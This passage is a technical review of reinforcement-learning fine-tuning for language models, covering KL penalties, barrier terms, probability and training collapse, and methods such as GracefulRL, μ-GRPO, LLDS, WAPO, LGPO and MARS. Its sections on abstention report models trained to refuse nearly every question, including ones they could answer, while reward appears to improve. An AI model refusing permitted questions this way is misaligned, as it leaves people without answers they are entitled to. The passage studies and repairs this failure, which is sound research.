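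Suppose the reference gives "yet" a probability of 0.01, and any probability "yet" loses goes to "so" and "but" in proportion to their own probabilities. The table shows the upward pull on the logit of "yet" for β = 1.

| Current probability of "yet" | Pull from KL(π‖ref) | Pull from KL(ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0023 | 0.0090 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00046 | 0.0099 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000092 | 0.0100 |

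On fresh samples, the reward's push is also proportional to π_i, so both penalties balance it at a probability above zero. If "yet" earns 1 less than the other tokens and β = 0.04, the coefficient in the original GRPO run, KL(π‖ref) balances the reward at a probability of about 10⁻¹³, which is no protection in practice. KL(ref‖π) balances it at about 0.0004.

KL(ref‖π) has the same form as the average of the logarithmic barrier r − 1 − log r over old samples, but its reference stays fixed, so the limit does not move down from round to round. The penalty can still fail on stale data, where the downward push of A·log π does not weaken as the probability falls. When the old policy and the reference give "yet" the same probability, the penalty can stop that probability from falling only if β is greater than |A|.

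### When a model learns to refuse everything

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* *and the KL Anchor*, study a case where the choice of KL has visible consequences. A model earns 1 for a correct answer, loses λ for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. If it would be right with probability q, answering earns on average

m = (1 + λ)·q − λ

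so it should answer when q is above λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 4.5, the threshold is 0.82.

Let σ be the probability of answering and v the log-odds of answering, which start at v₀. The push on v from the reward and the KL(π‖ref) anchor together is

σ·(1 − σ)·( m − β·(v − v₀) )

The reward gradient and the anchor's gradient both contain the factor σ·(1 − σ), so both shrink as the model stops answering, as does the gradient of an entropy bonus. Che and colleagues show that a KL(ref‖π) penalty would instead keep the answer rate above a floor proportional to β.

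This shared factor does not cause a collapse by itself. With a separate logit for each question, the model would learn to answer approximately the right ones. Collapse can occur when questions share parameters and answering everything loses points on average. With λ = 4.5, a question that the model gets right 90 percent of the time earns an average of 0.45 points per answer, while one it gets right 20 percent of the time loses 3.4. If both kinds are equally common, the losses reduce a shared tendency to answer, including on questions the model knows. Che and colleagues prove that, under explicit conditions, the average score then rises toward zero roughly as 1/t, where t is training time, so the reward curve seems to show improvement while the model is learning not to answer.

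GRPO also changes which questions are worth answering. When the model answers so rarely that a group of G attempts contains at most one answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer an advantage of +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever λ is. The effective penalty is therefore 1, which lowers the threshold for answering from 0.82 to 0.5.

Che and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, with the first token deciding whether it answered or refused. In all three runs, on 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten updates and to at most 0.00002 by update 8,000. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 percent of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge. In control runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median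 stayed at 1.000. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient measured zero and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the reward gradient in the control was 108.

A single run with the 7B model also collapsed within ten updates but recovered after more than 6,000. A probability can therefore stay near zero for thousands of updates and still recover. Both models come from the same family, and the researchers chose the mix of questions so that answering all of them would lose points.

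Their repair removes refusal from training. The model always answers and also reports a confidence c, for a score of

α·Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average push on c is 2·(q − c), which vanishes only when the confidence is correct. The system refuses only at deployment, when c is below the threshold. The weight α must exceed 1, because with a small α the model could earn more on hard questions by answering them worse and reporting low confidence.

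With α = 2, the 1.5B model went from answering 47 percent of questions to about 80 percent, and its accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. The 7B model answered 98 percent of questions and reached 94 percent accuracy. In these runs, a small trained readout on the model's internal state supplied the confidence, so the results don't show that the method works with confidence stated in words.

### A floor under every action

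Another option is to penalize low probabilities directly, without a reference model. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, add a logarithmic barrier to the expected reward J. For a single decision among n actions, the objective is

J + (μ/n)·Σ log π(a)

where μ is the weight of the barrier. Apart from a constant, the added term is −μ·KL(uniform‖π), where "uniform" gives every action the probability 1/n. Its push on the logit of action a is μ·(1/n − π(a)), which approaches μ/n as the action becomes rare.

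Suppose training has nearly stopped, with a total gradient no larger than μ/(2n). The reward and the barrier both push up the probability of an action with positive advantage, so the total can be this small only if the action's probability is at least 1/(2n). Agarwal and colleagues use this to prove that the policy's reward is within 2μ of the best possible for a single decision. In problems with many steps, the bound also grows with the horizon and with how poorly the starting situations cover those that an optimal policy visits. Gradient ascent reaches such a policy in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem and the required accuracy.

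This rules out the long plateau in the problem with 1,002 answers. While the best answer has a probability far below 0.0005, the gradient can't be small enough for training to stall. An entropy bonus gives no comparable guarantee. Entropy always lies between 0 and log n, while the barrier grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training with an entropy bonus also converges in a polynomial number of steps. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (2022) applies the same barrier to each player in a class of games with aligned incentives, and proves that when the gradient is small enough, no player can gain much by changing its own policy alone.

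The barrier also biases the policy toward bad actions. If an action's advantage is −1 and μ is 0.01, it keeps a probability of about 0.01/n. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 0.0000001 per token. But if nearly all of the tokens are bad choices at some position in the text, their combined probability is about 1 percent. If this held at every position, the chance of writing 1,000 tokens without a bad one would be about 0.00005. For language models, KL(ref‖π) is a more sensible barrier, because it gives each token a floor in proportion to its probability under the reference policy, so nonsense tokens get little probability.

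### Barriers on success and failure

A third kind of barrier protects the chance of a good outcome, not any particular token or answer. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, consider tasks that can end in success, error or a safe fallback such as declining to answer. The rewards are 1 for success, c for fallback and 0 for error, with c between 0 and 1. They observed that RLOO, which is REINFORCE with the average reward of the other samples as baseline, could end up always taking the fallback, and so could GRPO. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

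(1 − c)·log p_S + c·log(1 − p_E)

for each task, where p_S and p_E are the probabilities of success and error. The first term falls to minus infinity as success becomes impossible, and the second does so as error becomes certain.

The paper proves that the gradient of expected reward vanishes as any one outcome becomes certain, while the gradient of the new objective does not vanish as fallback or error becomes certain. Suppose the policy has one logit per outcome, c is 0.4, and the model almost always takes the fallback, with p_S = 0.001. The gradient with respect to the success logit is then about 0.0006 for expected reward and about 0.6 for the new objective.

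That result is for exact gradients. In practice, the algorithm divides the weight of each success by the number of successes among the samples for that task, and a task with no sampled successes gives no push toward success. With 16 samples and p_S = 0.001, about 1.6 percent of groups contain a success, so the average push is closer to 0.01 than to 0.6. This is still about 16 times the push from expected reward, but it vanishes as success becomes rarer. The role of sample count also fits Arora and colleagues' finding that more samples per task improved performance, particularly at high values of c.

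In a maze where an agent could either reach the goal or retreat to a safe square, GRPO and RLOO with a fallback reward of c = 0.4 learned within a few updates to retreat every time. With RLOO, the agent stopped using the safe square at c = 0.1, had some success but soon stopped improving at 0.2, and always retreated at every tested value from 0.3 upward. Entropy bonuses did not help. GracefulRL reached the goal more often and made fewer errors than two stronger baselines, one of which adjusted c to the current success rate.

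In the maths experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with instructions that ranged from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to being careful (c = 0.8). On AIME competition problems, the most careful setting reduced errors from 79.1 to 8.9 percent and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. On AbstentionBench, a test with many unanswerable questions outside maths, the score for abstaining correctly rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. With the 1.7B model and c = 0.4, the model trained with RLOO learned to abstain on every training problem, while the one trained with GracefulRL solved 21 percent and abstained on 58 percent.

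GracefulRL also had more successes and fewer errors than a method that trains the model to report its confidence and then applies a threshold. That method resembles the repair proposed by Che and colleagues, but its reward gives correctness a weight of exactly 1, and their analysis requires a weight above 1. The comparison therefore does not show whether GracefulRL is better than their repair.

In Minesweeper, where one wrong move ends the game, the model with c = 0.5 won 77.4 percent of games and hit a mine in 6.0 percent. A model trained without a fallback reward won 67.4 percent and hit a mine in 17.0 percent. RLOO at c = 0.5 neither won nor hit a mine, because it always took the fallback.

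An outcome barrier doesn't preserve different ways of succeeding. If "so" and "yet" both lead to correct answers, the chance of success, p_S, can stay high while "yet" disappears. The method also needs fresh samples to estimate the current p_S, and Arora and colleagues did not test it on stale data.

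## Does suppressing sampled tokens cause training collapse in language models?

Suppressing sampled tokens can contribute to training collapse, but a very low probability ratio on a single token looks more like a warning sign than the direct cause. When training reused each batch for about a thousand updates, the ratios of badly scored tokens fell before performance collapsed, but updates on the tokens that followed them caused most of the damage. Training can also collapse when every ratio is 1, and lowering the probability of wrong answers often improves a model. A barrier on single-token ratios could therefore prevent only some of these collapses.

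### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose the policy in the running example samples "yet", at a probability of 0.01, and gets an advantage of −1. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, derive the effect of one small step on A·log π. With s for the sampled token, i for any other token and η for the step size, the probabilities change by

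Δπ(i) = η · A · π(i) · (C − π(s) − π(i))

Δπ(s) = η · A · π(s) · (1 + C − 2π(s))

where C is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, 0.818 in this example.

| Token | Probability | Change in logit, per unit of η | Change in probability, per unit of η |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 0.90 | +0.90 | +0.083 |
| "but" | 0.09 | +0.09 | −0.065 |
| "yet" | 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.018 |

Although "yet" got the bad score, "but" loses more than three times as much probability, and "so" gains everything the other two lose. "But" loses probability even though its logit rises, because the logit of "so" rises ten times as much. "Yet" still loses the largest fraction of its starting probability.

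Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) analyses it for a model with fixed features and a trainable output layer. In that setting, the punished token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains. The remaining tokens tend to lose, especially when the distribution is already peaked and the punished token is rare. In the running example, "but" supplies 78 percent of the probability that "so" gains when "yet" gets the bad score, whereas "yet" supplies only 5 percent when "but" gets the bad score.

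Rewarding another token equally strongly at the same point in the text cancels the squeezing effect. But a good and a bad answer share a context only until they first differ. Ren tested what happens after that with a small model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before. Training on rewarded sequences alone flattened the model's distributions, while adding equally strong punishments on other sequences made them more peaked.

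Ren found a similar pattern in Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains on stored pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. After long training, even the preferred answers became less likely, and probability moved to whichever token the model already ranked first. Ren connects this to the repetitive text that models trained this way sometimes produce.

Based on the formula, a barrier should limit this side effect. With a target ratio of 0.8, the bad sample stops lowering the probability of "yet" once it reaches 0.008. By then, "but" has fallen from 0.09 to about 0.082. The barrier on "yet" therefore also limits how far this sample can lower "but", even if "but" is not in the batch. Other samples can still lower "but", and the next batch can reduce it by a similar proportion again.

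### Which updates cause collapse on reused data

Tian and colleagues looked for the updates that cause collapse when training reuses data heavily. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO at a staleness of 1,024. The usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 removed a growing share of tokens from the updates, and accuracy levelled off early. With a range of 0 to 5, the model learned well at first but then collapsed.

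A clipping range of 0 to 5 has no effect on badly scored tokens, so their objective is just the surrogate r·A. The average ratio of these tokens dropped sharply in the runs that collapsed but stayed close to 1 in the stable runs.

To separate the cause from the symptom, Tian and colleagues removed different tokens in low-scoring answers from the updates, starting once a token's ratio had fallen below 0.0001. They kept the range of 0 to 5.

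| Removed from badly scored answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Collapse |
| Only tokens with a ratio below 0.0001 | Collapse |
| Tokens after the first such token, except others below 0.0001 | Stable |
| All tokens after the first such token | Stable |
| The whole answer | Stable |

Their explanation is that GRPO ignores how likely the current policy is to reach each token. Suppose the probability of "yet" has fallen from 0.01 to 0.000001, so its ratio is 0.0001, while the next token in the stored answer still has a ratio of 1. GRPO multiplies the push on "yet" by 0.0001 but gives the next token its full push, even though the current policy would write "yet" at that point, and so reach the next token, only once in a million attempts. That full push can presumably still damage text that the model does write, because all contexts share parameters.

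A full correction would multiply the push on each token by the product of all earlier ratios in the answer. Tian and colleagues prove that leaving this product out can create an arbitrarily large mismatch between the contexts in the batch and those the current policy reaches. Let m be the share of the batch's tokens that come after a collapsed token and remain in the updates. If the current policy reaches them at most c times as often as the old policy did, with c below 1, the chi-squared divergence between the two sets of contexts is at least

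m · (1 − c)² / c

With m = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, this is about 100, even if each of those later tokens has a ratio of 1. The theorem measures the mismatch but doesn't prove that the mismatch makes training collapse.

The masking experiment is stronger evidence than the falling ratios alone because it tests the effect of changing the updates. It shows that training can collapse without further updates on the collapsed tokens themselves. Their earlier fall may still have harmed training, since the masks took effect only after a ratio had dropped below 0.0001. The successful masks also probably removed many more tokens than the unsuccessful one, and no condition removed an equal number of tokens at random.

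A barrier would act much earlier, when r first falls below its target. This suggests it could prevent a single token from making the rest of an answer unreachable. But it doesn't limit the product of the ratios. If the ratios for 42 tokens in an answer each settle at a target of 0.8, their product is below 0.0001, even though no single token has collapsed.

### Training with a veto on collapsed answers

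Tian and colleagues based a method called μ-GRPO on this diagnosis. It uses a clipping range of 0 to 5 and leaves out a badly scored answer if any of its tokens has a ratio below 0.0001. The model generates new answers only four times in 4,096 updates, which saves time otherwise spent switching between generation and training.

The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks, in percent. GRPO used the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 at both levels of staleness.

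| Model | GRPO, staleness 4 | GRPO, staleness 1,024 | μ-GRPO, staleness 1,024 | Hours, GRPO at staleness 4 | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 51.3 |

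μ-GRPO recovered most or all of the accuracy that GRPO lost on stale data, although it remained 2.1 points behind ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-8B. These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they would not reveal a decline near the end. On a programming benchmark, μ-GRPO scored 38.6 percent against 39.3 percent for GRPO and took less than half the time.

The veto removed 0.2 to 4 percent of tokens on average, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it removed 15 percent in the first round and less than 0.4 percent in each later round.

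At a staleness of 4, the veto never took effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even with the wide clipping range, because no badly scored token's ratio fell to 0.0001 within a batch. At ordinary levels of reuse, there might be few extreme ratios for a barrier to correct, although probabilities can still fall gradually from one batch to the next.

With the veto in place, removing the upper clipping limit of 5 on ratios reduced average accuracy from 48.0 to 43.6 percent. This limit affects only well-scored tokens, so preventing collapse toward zero was not enough to get the best result.

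### When correct answers become less likely

Bad scores can also lower the probability of good answers. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained language models to answer questions using a search engine. The model writes a query, reads the retrieved documents, and may search again before it answers. GRPO training repeatedly collapsed in this setting.

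They traced the collapse to what they call lazy likelihood displacement, in which the likelihood of correct answers stagnates or falls even though training rewards them. In the run they describe in detail, it went through three phases:

- Until about step 60, rewards rose but the likelihood of correct answers hardly changed.
- From step 60 to step 120, the likelihood declined slowly while rewards continued to rise and gradients stayed stable.
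- After step 120, the likelihood dropped sharply, gradients grew rapidly and rewards collapsed.

Deng and colleagues also measured how a single GRPO update on one question changed the likelihood of that question's correct answers. They used models from different stages of training and reset the model before each new question. They started with 50 questions and left out those where all the answers got the same score. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update made the correct answers less likely on more than half of the questions.

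In their theory, wrong answers do this when two conditions hold. The model must assign low probability to the wrong answers, which makes the push on them stronger, and it must represent them similarly to the correct answers, so that the push also affects the correct ones.

When a model uses search, its wrong answers often begin much like its correct ones. By step 140, about 60 percent of wrong answers began with a query that found the same documents as a correct answer's query. GRPO still lowered the probability of these queries because the final answer was wrong. As the model's answers became less likely, these updates grew stronger and made the answers even less likely.

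The squeezing effect alone doesn't explain this collapse. Squeezing concentrates probability on one token, which lowers entropy, but entropy rose sharply before these models collapsed. Bad scores on common tokens would raise entropy, and useful search queries inside wrong answers may well consist of such tokens. This is an inference, since Deng and colleagues did not sort the tokens by how common they were.

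Their remedy, LLDS, is close to a barrier. For each token in an answer with a zero or positive advantage, it adds the penalty

λ · max(0, −log r)

whenever the query or answer that contains the token has become less likely overall. The penalty grows without limit as r approaches zero, and its restoring force is λ at any ratio below 1. With λ = 0.2, that is 20 times the upward force of r·A on a well-scored token with A = 1 and r = 0.01.

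Without the penalty, training collapsed at around step 200. A weight of 0.01 delayed this to about step 220, while a weight of 0.2 kept training stable for at least 500 steps. Training with LLDS also remained stable on all four versions of Qwen2.5 tested, which had 3 or 7 billion parameters. With LLDS, the 7B base model averaged 0.480 on seven question sets, compared with 0.350 for the best pre-collapse GRPO checkpoint reported in earlier work.

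This result suggests that the falling likelihood of correct answers helped cause the collapse. It isn't conclusive, because the penalty also holds the whole policy closer to the old one. The evidence supports barriers on good and neutral samples more directly than barriers on bad ones. Unlike MARS, LLDS also protects samples with zero advantage.

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BAPO*, describe a related imbalance in training on stale data. They find that low-scoring samples dominate the gradient, suppress useful behaviour and can make gradients explode. They adjust the clipping limits during training to balance low-scoring and high-scoring samples.

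### Common and rare tokens fail differently

YSS and colleagues found that tighter clipping often did not help prevent collapse, although it should if bad samples cause collapse by moving too far from the old policy. They trained three small language models with GRPO or DAPO, a GRPO variant with separate upper and lower clipping limits. When they tightened the limit for badly scored tokens, clipping removed more of the tokens whose ratios had changed most, but training was not reliably more stable and sometimes collapsed.

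Clipping mainly affects rare tokens, because their probability ratios vary most. Pushing down a rare token usually lowers entropy. When clipping removes these pushes, it leaves the pushes on common tokens, which tend to raise entropy. Tighter clipping therefore reduces the total push and shifts the balance toward pushes that raise entropy.

To test this, YSS and colleagues called a sampled token common if its probability was at least C, the sum of squared probabilities, and rare otherwise. They then trained SmolLM3-3B on maths problems with updates from only one class of token at a time. The second column shows how a unit step would change the probabilities in the running example, where "so" is the only common token and "yet" represents the rare ones.

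| Updates kept | Change in "so", "but", "yet" | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good score, common token | +0.016, −0.015, −0.001 | Falls | Stable, but stopped improving early |
| Good score, rare token | −0.083, +0.065, +0.018 | Rises | Collapsed into increasingly random text |
| Bad score, common token | −0.016, +0.015, +0.001 | Rises | Collapsed into increasingly random text |
| Bad score, rare token | +0.083, −0.065, −0.018 | Falls | Improved at first, then collapsed into overconfident, often repetitive text |

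The last row is the case closest to probability collapse, and it did end in training collapse. Rewarding rare tokens also ended in collapse, with no bad scores involved, so suppression is one cause but not the only one. Rewarding "yet" raises "but", which earned no reward, more than three times as much as it raises "yet".

These runs don't show how much each class contributes in normal training, where the classes' effects partly offset each other. The results also varied by model. On Qwen3-4B, training on badly scored rare tokens did not collapse immediately. YSS and colleagues suggest this may be because the model's entropy was lower from the start.

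### Learning only from the better answers

The most stable way to divide the updates was by the sign of the advantage. Training on all badly scored tokens was fast at first but later collapsed, while training on all well-scored tokens matched DAPO. YSS and colleagues therefore propose Winner Advantage Policy Optimization, or WAPO, which leaves out every answer without a positive advantage. The remaining tokens contribute

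A · min(r, 1 + ε)

If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model answers a question correctly with probability q, the average update on fresh samples is the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by 1 − q, so training slows on questions the model already answers well.

WAPO, DAPO, GRPO and GSPO were each tested in 12 settings, combining four datasets with three models. Training collapsed in six settings with DAPO, in one with GRPO, and in none with WAPO or GSPO. However, GSPO, which clips one ratio for the whole answer, often stopped improving early.

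WAPO had the best score in five of the six settings where the model answered questions with a search engine. On HotpotQA, Gemma3-4B scored 34.9 percent with WAPO and 24.4 percent with the next-best method. In all six maths settings, however, WAPO trailed the best alternative by 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points. On AIME 2025 problems, the maths-trained Qwen3-4B scored at most 38 percent with WAPO, compared with 45 percent with GRPO.

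Removing bad samples kept training stable, which strengthens the case that they cause collapse in search tasks like those of Deng and colleagues. This doesn't show that rare tokens cause the collapse, because WAPO also removes the bad scores of common tokens. YSS and colleagues suspect common tokens in particular, because training only on common tokens, with both good and bad scores, collapsed quickly.

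The GRPO runs also weaken the case for a strict lower limit on the ratio. YSS and colleagues set ε to 9 because it worked best, so the lower end of the clipping range was −8. A ratio can't be negative, so clipping never stopped the probabilities of badly scored tokens from falling. GRPO still collapsed in only one of the 12 settings. This agrees with the μ-GRPO result that ratios rarely became extreme at low staleness, since the staleness here was 4.

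### Collapse when every ratio is 1

A barrier on the importance ratio can't explain or prevent a collapse in which the ratio never changes. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a task where the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They made one update per batch, so every ratio was exactly 1 at the time of the update. The model trained with GRPO improved at first, then drifted far from the original model and collapsed, despite a weak KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001.

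MARS and SPO would have made the same updates as GRPO throughout this run, because r was always 1 and their penalties have zero gradient there. Sampling from the current model weakens the update to each token as it becomes rare, but that evidently doesn't keep the whole model stable.

Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO) leaves out answers to which the model already assigns high probability, regardless of their scores. It averages the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens and skips the answer if the average exceeds −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.86. The objective for the remaining answers is A·log π, without an importance ratio. LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch.

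The reason they give is that confident distributions are easy to disturb. Changing a token's probability π by a small amount δ produces a KL divergence from the old to the new distribution of at least about

δ² / (2π(1 − π))

For a given δ, the formula gives a large value when π is close to 0 or 1. It applies equally to very rare tokens, so it doesn't by itself explain why only likely answers need to be skipped. Skipping unlikely answers as well brought no benefit in the tests.

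In the control experiments, skipping the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps. Skipping only the likely answers with good scores also led to collapse, so bad scores on likely answers were part of the problem. Training with LGPO still collapsed when it included some of the likely answers again, and it collapsed sooner when it included more of them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why these bad scores matter. The optimizer, Adam, rescales gradients, so even a small gradient on a confident token can cause a sizeable change. A wrong answer also contains many correct tokens that the model is confident about, and the bad score lowers their probabilities too. On Countdown, LGPO left out about a quarter of all tokens. Nearly half of these had zero advantage and would have contributed nothing anyway, 45 percent were badly scored, and only 6 percent were well scored.

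In ordinary training, LGPO performed about as well as GRPO. Its average score on four maths benchmarks was 26.0 percent against GRPO's 25.5 for the 3B model, and 34.0 against 33.0 for a 1.5B model. One pass through the data took 2.85 hours instead of 3.37, because LGPO doesn't need the old policy's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues tested only these two small models, with up to 16 updates per batch.

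Both LGPO and the experiments by YSS and colleagues suggest that bad scores on likely tokens contribute to collapse. A ratio barrier, like a fixed clipping range, allows these tokens the largest absolute changes in probability. With a target of 0.8, "so" can lose 0.18 but "yet" only 0.002. If suppressing likely tokens is the main danger, a ratio barrier puts its tightest limits on the wrong tokens.

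Zhang and colleagues also tested the ratio's two uses, weighting and clipping, separately in training with two updates per batch. Removing only the weighting had little effect, but removing only the clipping made GRPO unstable. That test removed the upper and lower limits together, so it doesn't show that falling ratios caused the instability. The μ-GRPO results without an upper limit suggest that rising ratios could account for part of it.

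### What wrong answers teach

Leaving out bad samples makes training more stable, but it can discard useful information. Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved when it learned only from wrong answers, and they also trained it only on correct ones. They measured how often the model solved a problem in one attempt and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded. The second measure shows whether the model has kept alternative ways to reach an answer. All figures are percentages.

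| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers gave almost the same single-attempt accuracy as GRPO and preserved the model's ability to solve problems when given many attempts, which training on correct answers reduced. The AIME differences are less reliable because the test has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 percent is two problems.

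Zhu and colleagues explain that a bad score raises the logits of all the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, which moves probability to plausible alternatives. This holds in the running example when "so" gets the bad score, as "but" gains most of the probability that "so" loses. It doesn't hold when "yet" gets the bad score, because the probability of "but" falls even though its logit rises. Bad scores on rare tokens have little effect in Zhu and colleagues' analysis, as on fresh samples. With A·log π on reused data, these scores keep their full strength and squeezing matters much more.

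This may be part of why training on bad samples alone worked for Zhu and colleagues but eventually collapsed for YSS and colleagues. The experiments also differ in models, tasks and learning rates, so the comparison can't settle the question.

The two groups also disagree about how harmful it is to learn only from good answers. WAPO had the best results on the search tasks even when the model got up to 32 attempts. One plausible reason is that WAPO reduces its updates on questions the model already solves, while the correct-only training of Zhu and colleagues keeps making successful answers more dominant.

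The wrong answers that are most useful for training may also be the most harmful. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites evidence that near misses teach a model much more than random errors do, and trains a separate model to produce wrong answers with plausible reasoning. But near misses share many steps with correct answers, and in the theory of Deng and colleagues, this similarity means that a bad score for a wrong answer can also lower the likelihood of a correct one. A barrier would keep near misses in training but limit how far each one can lower the probabilities of its tokens.

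Stopping the downward push on a token too early can also lower accuracy. When Tian and colleagues raised the threshold for their veto from 0.0001 to 0.01, average accuracy fell from 48.0 to 46.4 percent, and at 0.1 it fell to 45.2 percent. So some answers remained useful for training even after one of their tokens had lost more than nine tenths of its probability. These numbers don't apply directly to a barrier, because a veto discards the whole answer while a barrier affects only the token. But they suggest that a target ratio of 0.8 could be stricter than necessary on heavily reused data, and that a looser target might prevent extreme falls in probability while letting the model learn more from its mistakes.

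## Do barrier penalties improve training?

MARS matched or beat clipping and the quadratic penalty in all eight multi-agent environments where Wijesundara and colleagues compared them. Most of the gain came from three environments, and the experiments give only partial evidence that the barrier caused it. Other barriers on the old-policy ratio have worked well for language models, but they have not consistently outperformed the best methods without a barrier.

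### Scores on 47 cooperative tasks

Wijesundara and colleagues trained teams of agents with MARS, with MASPO's quadratic penalty and with multi-agent PPO's clipping, using ten random seeds per task. They rescaled each task's returns to a 0–1 scale and averaged the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of unusually good or bad runs.

| Environment | Type of task | Multi-agent PPO | MASPO | MARS |
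|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaxMen | Maze exploration | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| RWARE | Warehouse transport | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| AeroJAX | Air combat | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| SMAX | Combat between units | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| MPE | Simple movement tasks | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Search and Rescue | Finding targets | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Connector | Routing | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| JaxNav | Robot navigation | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

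MARS's margins over the better of the other two methods total 0.49, and 0.43 of that comes from PaxMen, RWARE and AeroJAX. MARS only tied with the better method in Connector and JaxNav. Wijesundara and colleagues also estimated the probability that a MARS run would beat a run of each other method, and found a statistically significant advantage over both in six of the eight environments.

In PaxMen, which has the largest gain, four to six agents start in the centre of a maze and collect dots. Each agent sees only a five-by-five grid around itself and has five possible actions. The team does best when its members spread out into different corridors, but they can't communicate and they share one network. The PaxMen result is also the least certain in the table, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.79 for MARS.

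PaxMen and RWARE give little feedback until the agents find a coordinated sequence of actions, so losing a useful action early could badly hurt training. This fits the argument for a barrier. However, Wijesundara and colleagues tracked the ratios on only two tasks, neither from PaxMen or RWARE, so it isn't known whether useful actions kept more of their probability in those environments.

The tuning also favoured MARS. An automated search tried 40 combinations of settings per task for multi-agent PPO and MASPO, and 80 for MARS because it has two target ratios to set. More importantly, the other two methods could use an ε of at most 0.2, while the targets for MARS could range from 0.1 to 10. If a good action has a probability of 0.01, a target of 10 lets samples of that action push its probability up to 0.1 on one batch, whereas clipping at 1.2 stops the push at 0.012. On tasks where success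 is rare at first, being able to make these larger increases might matter more than keeping probabilities away from zero.

### The penalty's shape and its limits

To separate the two explanations, Wijesundara and colleagues gave multi-agent PPO and MASPO separate upper and lower limits. They then retuned both methods and MARS over the same set of limits, with 80 trials each. They ran this comparison for about a billion steps on one air-combat task with eight aircraft per side and one navigation task with four robots.

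MARS still had higher or more stable returns on both tasks. Its smallest and largest ratios also remained steadier than those of the other two methods. The smallest ratios fell under both of those methods, and the largest spiked under MASPO, especially in air combat. Since all three methods could use the same limits, wider limits alone don't explain the advantage of MARS on these tasks.

Two other versions kept the MARS penalty but restricted its targets. One made the lower target the reciprocal of the upper (such as 2/3 and 1.5), and the other set both targets equally far from 1 (such as 0.5 and 1.5). Both kept the ratios stable, but the second learned more slowly, particularly in air combat. Tuning the two targets independently sometimes made learning faster or returns slightly higher. The shape of the penalty therefore seems to affect mainly stability, while the choice of targets affects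 mainly learning speed.

These ablations cover two of the 47 tasks, both with continuous actions. In such tasks, the ratio compares probability densities, and an agent almost never repeats exactly the same action. The ablations don't test what happens when the probability of one of five possible moves in a maze collapses, so they can't explain the gains in PaxMen and RWARE.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the barrier. MARS divides the quadratic penalty by r, which makes it much stronger near zero but much weaker at large ratios. For a well-scored sample with A = 1 and a target of 1.2, the slope of the objective with respect to r at r = 10 is −44 under MASPO and −2.2 under MARS. A few samples with very steep slopes could destabilize the network, and MASPO's largest ratios did spike. Some of the stability of MARS may therefore come from its gentler correction of large ratios.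 No version combined the barrier below r = 1 with the quadratic penalty above it, which would have separated the two effects.

The tuning runs for these environments were also short, at about 120 million steps, so the search could pick settings that learned quickly but became unstable later in a billion-step run. MARS tolerated such settings better, which is useful, but the other methods might have been more stable with settings chosen for long runs.

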